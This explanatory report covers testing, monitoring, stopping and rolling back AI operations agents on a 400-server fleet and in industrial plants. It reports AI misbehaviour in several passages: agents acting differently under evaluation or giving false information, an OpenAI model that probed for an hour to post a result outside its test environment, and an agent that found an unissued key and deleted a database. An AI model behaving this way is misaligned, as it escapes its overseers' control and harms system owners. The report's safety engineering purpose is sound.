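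The company must choose the length of the test before it begins. If the company restarts the test after every failure, an agent that fails in exactly 0.4 per cent of cases has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt and a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Why trials are rarely independent

The 3/n bound applies only if the trials are independent. On the 400 servers, one command updates 20 machines, so 750 server updates come from only about 38 commands. If a wrong command fails on all 20, the bound is about 8 per cent per command. The company can still accept this, because a command saves 20 times as much as a single update and its break-even rate is also 20 times higher.

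Repeated situations are a worse problem. Bilal and colleagues warn that collections of past incidents contain many near-duplicates, such as the same alert with the same repair. Suppose testers build 15 situations and run each one 50 times. If the agent nearly always responds the same way to a given situation, the 750 runs are evidence about only 15 cases. An agent that is wrong in 18 per cent of all situations would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing.

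A month without incidents may also have lacked the conditions that could cause one. If technicians take no servers out for repair during the trial, the stale inventory never misleads the agent. Testers can simulate a server being out for repair in the copy, and the company should report those results separately from the routine cases so that many easy successes don't hide them.

The failure count also includes only the errors that technicians notice. If they notice only half of the agent's wrong proposals, 750 proposals without a known error support a rate below 0.8 per cent, twice the figure the company needs. The company can estimate how many errors technicians miss by adding some deliberately wrong proposals to the queue.

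Agents may also behave differently in a test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent can alter its behaviour to get good results under evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or given false information, but it gives no figures for how often this happens. An agent can also behave differently without any deception, because a model responds to everything it reads, and a test copy of the system may have three servers, made-up customers and an empty ticket queue.

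One check is to give the agent recorded inputs from live work and compare its error rate on the copy with its error rate when it proposes real updates. A large difference would mean the copy is a poor guide to live performance. The Directorate also recommends varying when a test runs and whether other agents are present, and running the same prompt many times. If the agent sends a wrong command in one reply out of 50, a tester who runs the prompt once has a 98 per cent chance of missing the error.

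No test before the grant can fully reproduce unattended work, since even the agent that proposes live updates has different tools from the agent that installs them. The first weeks of a limited grant are therefore still part of the test, and the update service must enforce its limits however the agent behaves.

### The autonomy ladder

Bilal and colleagues place operations agents on a four-level ladder. Each level has a contract that sets out the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must gather, the checks it cannot bypass, the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets for time, cost and risk.

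| Rung | What the agent may do | Evidence it must provide | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | Observations with their source and, where possible, their age | Removal of sensitive data, required citations |
| Analyst | Run queries to diagnose a fault | A record of its queries, several possible causes and checks for contradictions | Rules for stopping and calling a person, no unsupervised changes |
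| Planner–executor | Draft changes and carry out a few approved kinds | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate and evidence that rollback is possible | Independent checks of the change, staged rollout, a rollback plan |
| Closed loop | Detect and repair faults continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, the condition that triggered the repair and evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, regular audits |

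The server agent is on the planner–executor rung both before and after the grant, because that rung includes both drafting and making changes. The company would therefore miss the most important change if it relied on the ladder alone. However, Bilal and colleagues do treat independent checks, rollout, rollback and audit as binding from the point where an agent first receives a tool that executes changes.

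Most of the evidence in the table concerns a single piece of work, such as one diagnosis or one change. A company deciding whether to grant an agent the next level of permission also needs evidence about the agent's work as a whole. Bilal and colleagues rank tests by how realistic they are. Answering questions about logs shows only that a model can produce plausible text. Replaying past incidents shows whether an agent asks for the right information and stops when it should. An agent that drafts changes needs a test environment where those changes take effect. An agent that will execute changes also needs a trial on a small part of the system, with a rollback condition agreed in advance.

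Of the 13 systems in the survey, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner–executors. None had reached the closed-loop rung with independent evidence that it was safe, and four of the five planner–executors had been evaluated only in controlled settings. Bilal and colleagues present the ladder as a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that companies following it have fewer losses.

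### When a good record does not transfer

It seems fair to give an agent more autonomy as it builds up a good record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends trust scores for agents, which fall when an agent behaves oddly, but does not explain how to calculate them. A single score can easily mislead. Suppose a company's agent handles 980 routine updates correctly and gets two of 20 database updates wrong. Its overall success rate is 99.8 per cent, but if the company then puts it in charge of database updates, it will fail about one time in ten.

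The record may also make the agent look better than it is because of how people chose its work. If technicians keep the difficult updates for themselves, the agent's error rate will look better than theirs even if the agent is worse at any given task. Safeguards have a similar effect. If the update service refused all five of an agent's bad commands, the agent caused no outages, but those commands should still count as failures in its record. The company should keep separate records for each kind of task and each model version.

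Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score that takes account of unfamiliar work:

Risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Novelty is the distance from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise what the change affects. The company has to choose the weights α, β and γ. An agent with a perfect record on routine updates would still get a high score for its first database update. Bilal and colleagues advise less autonomy when coverage is low.

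Because the terms are added together, a low value for one can offset a high value for another. Suppose all three range from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of one third. A familiar, fully tested update to all 400 servers scores 0.33, while a new kind of update to one group, also fully tested, scores 0.35, so the fleet-wide update looks slightly safer. Bilal and colleagues also require every change to pass separate checks, and the company can prevent this result by making the limit on blast radius one of those checks.

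Success in the other 17 groups is weak evidence for extending the grant to the three that hold customers' data. Before updating one of those three, the agent must establish that the other two hold complete copies, a decision it never faces elsewhere. The company could not wait for a record on the data groups themselves either. It calculated that the permission would be worthwhile only if the agent added less than a 0.06 per cent chance of losing the data each month, and demonstrating that would take more than 400 years without a loss. It would be better to have the update service block updates to a data group unless the other two copies are complete, a safeguard engineers can test in an afternoon.

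## How is an agent monitored, stopped and its work undone?

The server company granted the agent permission based on facts that may change. Traffic may grow, the supplier may replace the model, or an engineer may give the agent's account access to the firewall logs again. Monitoring should alert the company when one of these facts changes, ideally before any server fails.

### From assumptions to alarms

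Each assumption in the decision record needs a signal that would show it to be false, a threshold for that signal, and a response that staff have agreed on in advance.

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 servers are enough at the busiest hour | Servers needed at each day's peak | More than 350 | Engineers recalculate the limit before the next run |
| The count of working servers is right | Gap between the update service's count and a separate count based on customer traffic | More than two servers for five minutes | The update service starts no new group |
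| The agent seldom sends a wrong command | Commands that the update service refuses | Three in a month | The agent goes back to proposing |
| The agent cannot delete logs | A weekly attempt to delete a test log from the agent's account | One success | The technician suspends the agent |
| The model and its instructions are the ones that passed the tests | Version recorded with each command | Any difference | The agent goes back to proposing |
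| Faults appear within a day of an update | Time from installation to first failure | More than 24 hours | The company lengthens the waits in its rollout |
| A technician can take over at night | Time to answer a test call | More than ten minutes | No runs at night |

The threshold for traffic is below 360 because staff need time to respond. If demand grows by one server a week, a warning at 350 gives them about ten weeks.

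The threshold of three refused commands a month allows for occasional errors. If the agent issues 50 commands a month, one in 100 is wrong and the update service refuses every wrong one, three or more refusals will occur in about 1.4 per cent of months. If the error rate rises to one in ten, they will occur in 89 per cent of months. A threshold of two would detect the rise more often, but it would also cause a false alarm in about 9 per cent of months when the error rate was still one in 100.

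None of these signals depends on the agent's own account of its work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs, and it advises running agents where they cannot write to those logs. The company also needs a plan for when a signal stops arriving. If the monitoring system crashes, a dashboard may keep showing the last valid count for hours. The update service should treat an old count as missing and not start a new group.

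### Signs that come before damage

Signs of damage such as failed servers, customer complaints and missing copies of data are hard to dispute, but they come late. Refused commands, repeated retries and growing scope can appear earlier, while the company's limits still hold.

Refused commands are near misses, but a busy team may ignore them because they do no harm. The Directorate advises prioritizing reviews of cases where a safeguard stopped an agent or a person turned down its request.

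One retry usually means that a message got lost, but ten retries with slightly different commands may mean that the agent is looking for a way around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods, which often kept trying when it met a restriction that would have made earlier models give up. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it post a result outside its test environment. A monitor that checks each attempt separately may never raise an alarm about such behaviour, but one that counts failed attempts over the whole run has a chance of catching it within the hour.

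An agent's growing scope may show up as longer runs, requests for more server groups, or access to files it never needed before. If the agent normally opens 40 files to plan an update and today opens 400, someone should find out why. The Directorate also suggests flagging differences between an agent's stated plan and its actions. For example, an agent that announces a version check on group 7 has no obvious reason to open the backup system's settings.

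Early signs of trouble are ambiguous, because an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault also retries commands and reads more files than usual. The first response should therefore be cheap. Pausing the agent for an hour while a technician checks it costs the company about $24 in lost savings.

### Ways to stop an agent

A rate limit slows the agent down even if nobody has noticed a problem. The update service accepts one group every 15 minutes, whichever copy of the agent sends the command. If each copy had its own limit, ten copies could disable ten groups at once. But the rate limit doesn't block faulty updates, so one could still reach all 17 permitted groups in four and a quarter hours.

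A circuit breaker is an automatic cut-off that stops work after a set number of failures. Podala Narasimha lists runaway repair loops among the threats from operations agents. For example, an agent may keep rebooting a server that cannot start because its disk is full. The reboots cannot help, and each may erase evidence of the cause. After two failed repairs, the update service could refuse further commands for that server until a technician resets the circuit breaker.

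Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks new commands, but some work may continue. A key that lasts 15 minutes may keep working until it expires, which is long enough for the agent to start another group. The update service also carries out commands it has already accepted, because it runs them under its own account. The stop procedure must therefore clear the service's queue. It should also cut the agent's network connection in case the agent has found another key, as one did at PocketOS.

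The Directorate recommends that an agent hand over to a person by default when it is uncertain. This works only if somebody answers and can quickly see the state of the system. The technician needs a list from the update service showing which servers have the new version, which are partway through and which are untouched, along with every repair the agent has tried. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the update service should finish updating the servers it has started and leave the rest alone.

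### Why stopping halfway can be dangerous

Updating a server involves installing the new files, rebooting and running a test. If the work stops during installation, the server may be left with files from both versions and fail to start. If it stops between installation and reboot, the old version keeps running with the new one installed but unused. The server appears normal until it next restarts, perhaps after a power cut weeks later, and then runs a version that nobody has tested on it.

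The company therefore needs two stop commands. The normal one lets the update service finish and test the servers it is working on. The emergency one halts everything immediately. It is for updates that are destroying data, because losing data is worse than leaving a server unable to start.

A lost reply can leave an agent equally unsure of what has happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents at different points in simulated office and cloud tasks. The table shows how often two commercial models recovered on four multi-step tasks, counting only trials in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong.

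| Agent's response to the fault | Fault before the change | Fault midway | Fault after the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check the state, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first helped a great deal when the change was complete and only the reply was missing. When the change was only partly complete, checking helped in just one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent found that the new version of a service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In the other tasks, the check missed the half-finished work or the agent had no permitted way to repair it. One failed because the agent did not remove a leftover lock file. The server company therefore needs to provide tools for both finding and repairing half-updated servers.

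A better remedy for lost replies is to give each command a unique label, so that the receiving service recognises a repeat and ignores it. Across 12 tasks, agents recovered from lost replies in 33 per cent of trials when only some services did this, and in 97 per cent when all of them did. If the server company's update service runs each labelled command only once, a repeated reboot command cannot take a group down again an hour later.

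Sah and colleagues used simulated services, introduced one fault at a time, and added the check-first method after their main experiment. The differences are large enough to suggest which remedy suits which kind of fault, but the exact percentages may not hold in live systems.

### Four kinds of reversal

"Rollback" can refer to several procedures, each of which leaves some things unrecovered.

| Kind | On the 400 servers | What it cannot recover |
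|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Put back the old software or last night's copy of the data | Transactions made since the copy |
| Delayed deletion | Keep deleted disks for 48 hours | Data that the agent overwrote, or a deletion that nobody noticed in time |
| Compensating action | Refund a double charge or send a correction | Whatever people did in the meantime |
| Rebuilding | Reinstall a server from a clean copy of its software | Anything stored only on that server, including traces of an intruder |

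Restoring saved data can cause a loss. If the last copy dates from two in the morning and staff find the error at two in the afternoon, restoring it discards 12 hours of orders. The company can avoid this by keeping a separate record of transactions and replaying the good ones. Going back to an earlier version of software is usually safer, unless the new version has converted the database to a structure that the old version cannot read. Such a conversion is hard to reverse, so it should be a separate step with its own approval. GuardedAct gives all configuration rollbacks the same reversibility score, which cannot reflect these differences.

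Railway's 48-hour recovery window is an example of delayed deletion. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method in an agent system that repairs cloud services. When an agent tries to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. The delay must be long enough for staff to notice the mistake, even over a long weekend. Longer delays take up more storage and keep data that a customer may have asked the company to erase.

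A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Sah and colleagues give the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and charges the customer a second time. A refund returns the money, but it may not cover the overdraft fee that the customer paid in the meantime. The refund can also fail or run twice, so it needs the same protection as the payment.

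Rebuilding a server is the best choice when nobody can be sure what is on it, for example after a break-in. The company should save the disk for investigators first.

None of these methods can make leaked information secret again. The company can replace a leaked password, but not a customer's leaked medical history. Deleting a message also doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it. OpenAI quickly closed the public post that its model had made, but other people had already read it and used its method in their own work.

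### Backups and rehearsal

A backup protects against the agent only if the agent cannot damage it. The company should keep its backups under a separate account. The accounts used by the agent and the update service may add copies but must not be able to change or delete them. A tester can check this by collecting every key in the files that the agent can read and trying to delete a test backup with each one.

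The backups must also go back far enough. If the company keeps seven nightly copies and an error corrupts data for ten days before anyone notices, all seven copies contain the error. Also keeping one copy from each month would preserve an older state, but restoring it would lose the work done since then.

Staff should rehearse the rollback before the company grants the permission. They can install a harmless update on one group, roll it back and time the work. They should also restore a data group onto empty machines and compare the records with the original. A technician should do all this without the agent, because the agent may be the cause of a real incident.

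A rehearsal can reveal that rollback is much slower than people expect. If rolling back one group takes 30 minutes and the company does one group at a time, 17 groups take eight and a half hours. A rehearsal can also reveal conflicts between safeguards. If a faulty update has already disabled 40 servers, exactly 360 remain, and the update service will not reboot any of them. Staff must then repair the failed servers before they can remove the update from the working ones, and they should know this before a real rollback.

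### STRATUS and the value of undoing failed repairs

An agent that can reverse its failed repairs can also try more of them. STRATUS uses separate agents to detect faults, diagnose them, make repairs and undo repairs. Only one agent may change the system at a time. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system, and it limits the repair to 20 commands. It then compares the severity of the fault before and after:

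severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much each item matters. If the severity has not risen, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise it undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example in the paper, a repair with a bad software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the repair brings it back to 15.

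Chen and colleagues tested the system with OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt. With only 13 problems, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the gap between three and nine solved problems is good evidence that failed repairs hinder later ones. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in another benchmark, ITBench. In eight of the 18, however, it relied on a component restart to remove the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in reality, where a wrong setting or a defective disk would remain after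 a restart.

STRATUS guarantees only that the severity is no higher after a repair than before it. At the server company, a repair could take 100 servers down for five minutes, cause an outage for customers, and still satisfy this guarantee by restoring the servers. The limit of 360 must therefore hold throughout the repair.

The severity score can also miss harm. With equal weights, a repair that clears three alerts and disables two machines counts as an improvement. A repair that corrupts data does not change the score unless it triggers an alert.

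The guarantee also assumes that the undo is exact and that nobody else changes the system during the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. At the server company, a technician might correct a setting while the agent is working, and the undo could then restore the wrong setting.

STRATUS made at least five retries on more than 30 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems, so a cut-off after two failed repairs would have stopped it early on many of them. The server company could allow more attempts for repairs that it can fully undo and keep the cut-off at two for the rest. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones might need fewer attempts.

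### AIR and repair after each action

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for harm after each of an agent's actions. Each of the system's rules names the tool that triggers the check, describes an incident in ordinary language and lists the steps for repairing it. For example, after an agent runs some code, a rule may check whether a copy of a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, looks for others and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

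The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. These are the totals across their risk categories:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | 567 | 542 | 122 |
| Handling objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Using a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

AIR made few repairs for the coding agent because the researchers judged the harm irreversible in 18 of the test's 25 incident categories, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. In those categories, they counted AIR as successful if the new rule would prevent the incident from happening again. AIR repaired every incident in the other seven.

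A check after the action comes too late for such incidents. AIR took about seven seconds to detect an incident after the coding agent acted, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. The server company could use such checks for reversible changes, but it has to block irreversible ones beforehand.

Xiao and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch incidents that nobody foresaw. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, the detection rate for the coding agent was 85 per cent, and some rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. AIR also relies on the agent to judge whether its own action caused harm. An agent that mistakes a server restart for success may make the same mistake when it checks.

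The new rules cut incidents in 100 coding tasks from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. But each round used the same tasks, and the paper does not report how much legitimate work the new rules would block. AIR's original checks raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 3.5 per cent, but they made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

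The most useful result for the server company is that the browser agent's repairs succeeded in 98 per cent of cases when the rule listed the steps, but in 77 per cent when the agent had to devise its own. The company should therefore write down and test a repair for each failure it can foresee, before it happens.

### Staged rollout across the 20 groups

In a staged rollout, the company applies an update to a small part of the system first and widens it only if the results are good. The company keeps its limit of one group at a time and adds longer waits between stages:

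| Stage | Servers with the new version | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary group | 20 | 24 hours |
| Three more ordinary groups | 80 | 24 hours |
| The other 13 ordinary groups | 340 | 24 hours |
| Three data groups, which a technician updates one at a time | 400 | 24 hours between groups |

The rollout takes about five days, well within the 14 days allowed for security fixes. A 24-hour wait includes the day's busiest hour and gives slow faults time to appear. An update that exhausts a server's memory after six hours would reach 20 servers, compared with 340 if the agent did not wait.

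During each wait, the monitoring system should compare the updated servers with those still running the old version at the same time of day. Errors may rise on all servers at the busiest hour, and comparing them with the previous night's errors would make the update look like the cause. The first group should also contain the same mix of machines as the rest, since an update may fail on only one type of disk.

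Some faults will take longer to appear than any reasonable wait. An update that breaks the monthly billing run may be on all 400 servers by the time the run begins. The company can look for such faults by moving the clock forward in a copy of the system.

Waiting also increases the risk of a break-in if criminals are already using the flaw that the update fixes. If the chance of a break-in is 1 per cent a day and a break-in costs $2 million, the first two waits add $40,000 in expected losses. They are worthwhile only if they have more than a 2 per cent chance of preventing a $2 million outage. If the chance of a break-in is 0.01 per cent a day, the waits add only $400 in expected losses, and a chance of preventing the outage above 0.02 per cent is enough to justify them. The company could therefore shorten the waits to an hour for urgent fixes while still updating only one group at a time.

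### Withdrawing and restoring the permission

The Directorate recommends that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The company should decide beforehand which events trigger the restriction, because a team that depends on the agent will be inclined to explain away a warning.

| Event | Immediate response | Before the permission returns |
|---|---|---|
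| The agent uses a key that nobody gave it, or gets around a refusal | Suspend the agent and replace the keys | Analyse everything the agent can reach |
| A safeguard fails its test | Suspend the agent | Repair it and retest every safeguard that uses the same data |
| The agent destroys or leaks customers' data | Suspend the agent | Repeat the whole analysis |
| The update service refuses three commands in a month | Return to proposing | Find the cause and add the situation to the tests |
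| One group fails in a way the analysis predicted, and the limits hold | Pause until a technician has reviewed it | Check that failures remain within the expected rate |

The last row matters because the company has already accepted that a few updates will fail. If every failure ended the agent's permission, staff would have a reason not to report small ones. An unforeseen event should reopen the analysis even if it does no damage, because it shows that the analysts missed something.

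OpenAI's account from July 2026 describes such a withdrawal. The company had given a limited number of internal users access to a long-running model and was monitoring its work. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. In some cases, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access, and users can now inspect the work more easily.

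To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before running. Hazard analysts would rate the command by the harm it could have done, so "low severity" seems too low a rating.

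OpenAI also notes that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. Before restoring the permission, the server company should therefore repeat each incident many times in its copy of the system. About 30 runs without a failure would suggest that the failure rate is below one in ten.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the first weeks after it restored access. It later wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its work on monitoring and containment had become more urgent because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that one of OpenAI's upcoming models might have critical cyber abilities. A few weeks without a reported problem are limited evidence that a restored permission is safe, so the server company should restore the agent's access to two groups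 first and set a new end date.

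## What is different when the agent works on physical equipment?

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as those in a power station or a water works. A wrong command to this equipment can burn out a motor, release a chemical or injure someone. A technician can reinstall a server after a bad update, but a rollback can't undo these harms. An agent that works on OT needs the same kind of hazard analysis as the server agent, but injury comes first on the list of losses, and some of the safeguards that protect servers don't work on OT.

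Many of those safeguards need time. A large generator's shaft may turn 3,000 times a minute, or 250 times in the five seconds a language model might take to produce a command. If a fault does its damage within one second, neither a technician nor a second model can intervene in time. Physical equipment is also harder to stop safely. A server can stay off for a week without harm, but the shaft of a hot steam turbine can bend if it stops turning before it has cooled, so shutting the turbine down takes a sequence of steps that can itself go wrong.

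### Where AI runs in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and networks in levels, from sensors at the bottom to business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the model to show where AI is or could be used. CISA published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

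| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | The sensors supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room displays and supervision of one process | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
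| 3 | Supervision and records of the whole site | Models predict which equipment needs maintenance and advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models plan work and analyse data from the plant |

The AI on levels 0 to 3 is mostly narrow software that makes predictions from measurements. Language models typically run on levels 4 and 5, away from the machinery.

However, an agent's level does not show which machines its decisions can affect. For example, an agent may manage inspection dates in a scheduling program on the business network. If it moves an inspection from March to June, it sends no command to the plant, but a generator may run three months longer with a cracked part. The hazard analysis should therefore trace each permission to the machines it affects.

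Some permissions come with new equipment. According to CISA, manufacturers increasingly build AI into operational technology (OT) devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises plants to require suppliers by contract to explain the AI features and let the plant's operators switch them off. The supplier should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

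### The December 2025 principles

CISA's firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety. The guidance is voluntary, gives no measurements to support this judgement and does not define a safety decision. A cautious reading would include any decision that removes or delays a protection against injury, even if the decision seems administrative. On that reading, a language model may draft a maintenance schedule but not decide to postpone an inspection for cracks.

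The guidance also favors designs in which the plant sends data out and nobody outside has standing access to its network. For example, a computer in the plant might copy vibration readings to an outside server every minute. The agent reads the copy and cannot open a connection back into the plant. An intruder who takes over the agent can steal data or falsify its advice but can't reach the controllers.

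This arrangement suits an agent that only gives advice. Allowing an agent to order a shutdown weakens the protection, because its requests must be able to reach the plant. The plant can limit this access by having the agent leave its request on the outside server. A program inside the plant collects the request and accepts only one fixed message, "shut down generator 4".

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI only advises, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for managing changes. If it changes how equipment runs, the plant should add points at which a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the machine's state. For instance, an agent might run a cooling pump at between 60 and 80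 per cent of full speed, while an operator decides whether to go outside that range and what to do when two thermometers disagree or the generator is starting up. The triggers must come early enough for the operator to respond. If a generator overheats 20 minutes after its cooling weakens and an operator takes 15 minutes to respond, the sensors must detect the fault within five minutes.

Plants should also decide when to return to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance falls below a set level. This fallback works only if staff can still do the job without AI. CISA warns that they may lose that skill, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

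Returning to the old method can be slow in maintenance. Suppose the AI has postponed inspections on ten generators when the plant stops trusting it. If a single crew does the inspections and each takes two days, the plant will need 20 days to catch up. Until then, it will be running some generators based on predictions it no longer trusts.

AI creates new ways for the plant to fail. CISA asks operators to add these failure states to their safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The system might stop sending predictions, or raise so many alarms that operators ignore them. It might also keep making confident predictions after a sensor has come loose, which is more dangerous because the screen looks normal. CISA suggests software that detects outliers in the AI's output. This would catch a sudden jump, but perhaps not a loose sensor that makes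 a failing generator look healthy. A weekly reading with a handheld vibration meter could reveal that problem.

### Safety systems that the agent cannot reach

Many plants have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves, which shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure exceeds a limit. This system is valuable because it works even if everything else has failed, and in layers of protection analysis it counts as a safeguard only if it is independent. An agent must therefore be unable to change the safety system's limits, block its signals or switch it off.

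Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for a tangible argument to support any claim that an AI system has no effect on safety functions. Separating the networks is only part of that argument, because the agent and the safety system may still rely on the same sensor. The AI may also affect the people who respond to emergencies. Adelard warns that frequent false alarms can put operators and other systems under stress even if the AI has no safety role. An agent that schedules maintenance can also weaken a safety system it has no connection to by postponing tests of that system's valves.

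Adelard describes AI that can trigger a shutdown, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. This kind of influence may be acceptable if the agent can stop a machine earlier than the safety system would but can never prevent or delay a shutdown. Needless shutdowns still interrupt the plant's work, so this function also needs evidence that it is reliable.

### Predicting generator failures

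CISA's guidance describes a fictional organisation considering AI for maintaining an industrial generator. The system should detect potential failures 30 days in advance, reduce downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. False alarms must be rare, and every alarm must come with enough context for staff to act on it. Collecting the data must not push the network above 80 per cent of its capacity, and the organisation must protect the data and log any access or changes.

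The only risk in the example is that the organisation might replace equipment too early. The example omits the opposite error, a missed failure, although CISA warns elsewhere in the guidance that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses.

The targets might not reveal this error. Suppose a plant's 20 generators have a total of 400 hours of downtime a year. Four failures cause 60 hours each, and planned maintenance takes up the other 160. If the AI predicts two of the failures and the plant prevents each with a ten-hour planned repair, downtime falls by 100 hours, or 25 per cent. This meets the target even though the AI missed the other two failures, either of which could injure someone nearby.

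Engineers can usually make a prediction system catch more failures if they accept more false alarms. Suppose the AI assesses each of the 20 generators every month, and four of the year's 240 assessments come shortly before a failure. A missed failure costs $400,000 and a needless replacement $20,000.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms on healthy generators | 5% | 1% |
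| Missed failures a year | 0.4 | 2 |
| Needless replacements a year | About 12 | About 2 |
| Cost of both errors a year | About $400,000 | About $850,000 |

The sensitive setting costs less than half as much as the strict one, even though about three in four of its alarms are false. But the maintenance department pays for the needless replacements, while most of the cost of a failure may be lost production, which appears in another department's accounts. A target for cutting maintenance costs would then give the department a reason to choose the strict setting.

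ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. False alarms create extra work, and missed defects create safety risks that need another safeguard. ONR adds that good manufacturing leaves few real defects for a model to learn from. Rare failures also make a system hard to judge. If the generator AI catches 11 of the 12 failures in its first three years, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 62 to almost 100 per cent.

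A 30-day warning does not help with faults that develop faster. If a blocked oil line destroys a bearing within an hour, only an automatic shutdown can protect the generator.

### Postponing an inspection or ordering a shutdown

Suppose the plant now wants an agent to act on the predictions by moving inspections and stopping generators itself. The analysts would find new unsafe control actions:

| Unsafe control action | Possible loss |
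|---|---|
| The agent postpones an inspection while an undetected crack is growing | The generator breaks apart and injures someone |
| The agent postpones a test of the safety system's valves | The safety system fails when the plant needs it |
| The agent orders a shutdown when other generators are already out | A hospital loses power |
| The agent stops a turbine without the cooling steps | The shaft bends |
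| The agent does not order a shutdown, and operators have come to rely on it | The generator overheats before anyone acts |

If an agent wrongly postpones a generator inspection, the mistake can go unnoticed. The inspection is an independent check on the prediction, and without it nobody opens the generator. The records then show another month without a known defect. If engineers later retrain the prediction model on those records, it may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

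Adelard's risk ratings help compare the two permissions. The ratings depend on how much an AI failure affects safety functions and whether ordinary monitoring or a person would detect the failure.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

A needless shutdown is easy to notice, but wrongly postponed maintenance may go unnoticed until the part breaks. If the two have the same effect on safety functions, the postponement therefore gets the higher rating. Permission to postpone maintenance may need stronger evidence than permission to stop a machine, even though postponement looks like paperwork. Adelard's ratings are judgements, and they leave out how often failures happen because that is hard to determine for AI.

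The program that stores the inspection dates could allow the agent to postpone an inspection only once, by 30 days at most, and never for the safety system. The plant should also carry out a random sample of the postponed inspections on their original dates. If the agent postpones 60 inspections a year and the plant still does one in five on time, it gets 12 checks a year. Even if all 12 find nothing wrong, as many as 22 per cent of the agent's postponements could be mistakes. The plant would need about five years of checks that find nothing wrong to support the claim that fewer than 5 per cent are mistakes.

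The plant's control system should refuse the agent's request to shut down a generator unless enough others are running, and should carry out the cooling steps itself. The safety system can still stop the generator at any time. Only people should have permission to restart it, because a technician may be working inside.

### Aviation maintenance

Regulators have begun to describe what evidence they want before AI takes on such work. EASA (2026), a paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency for a conference of aviation authorities, divides AI into four levels:

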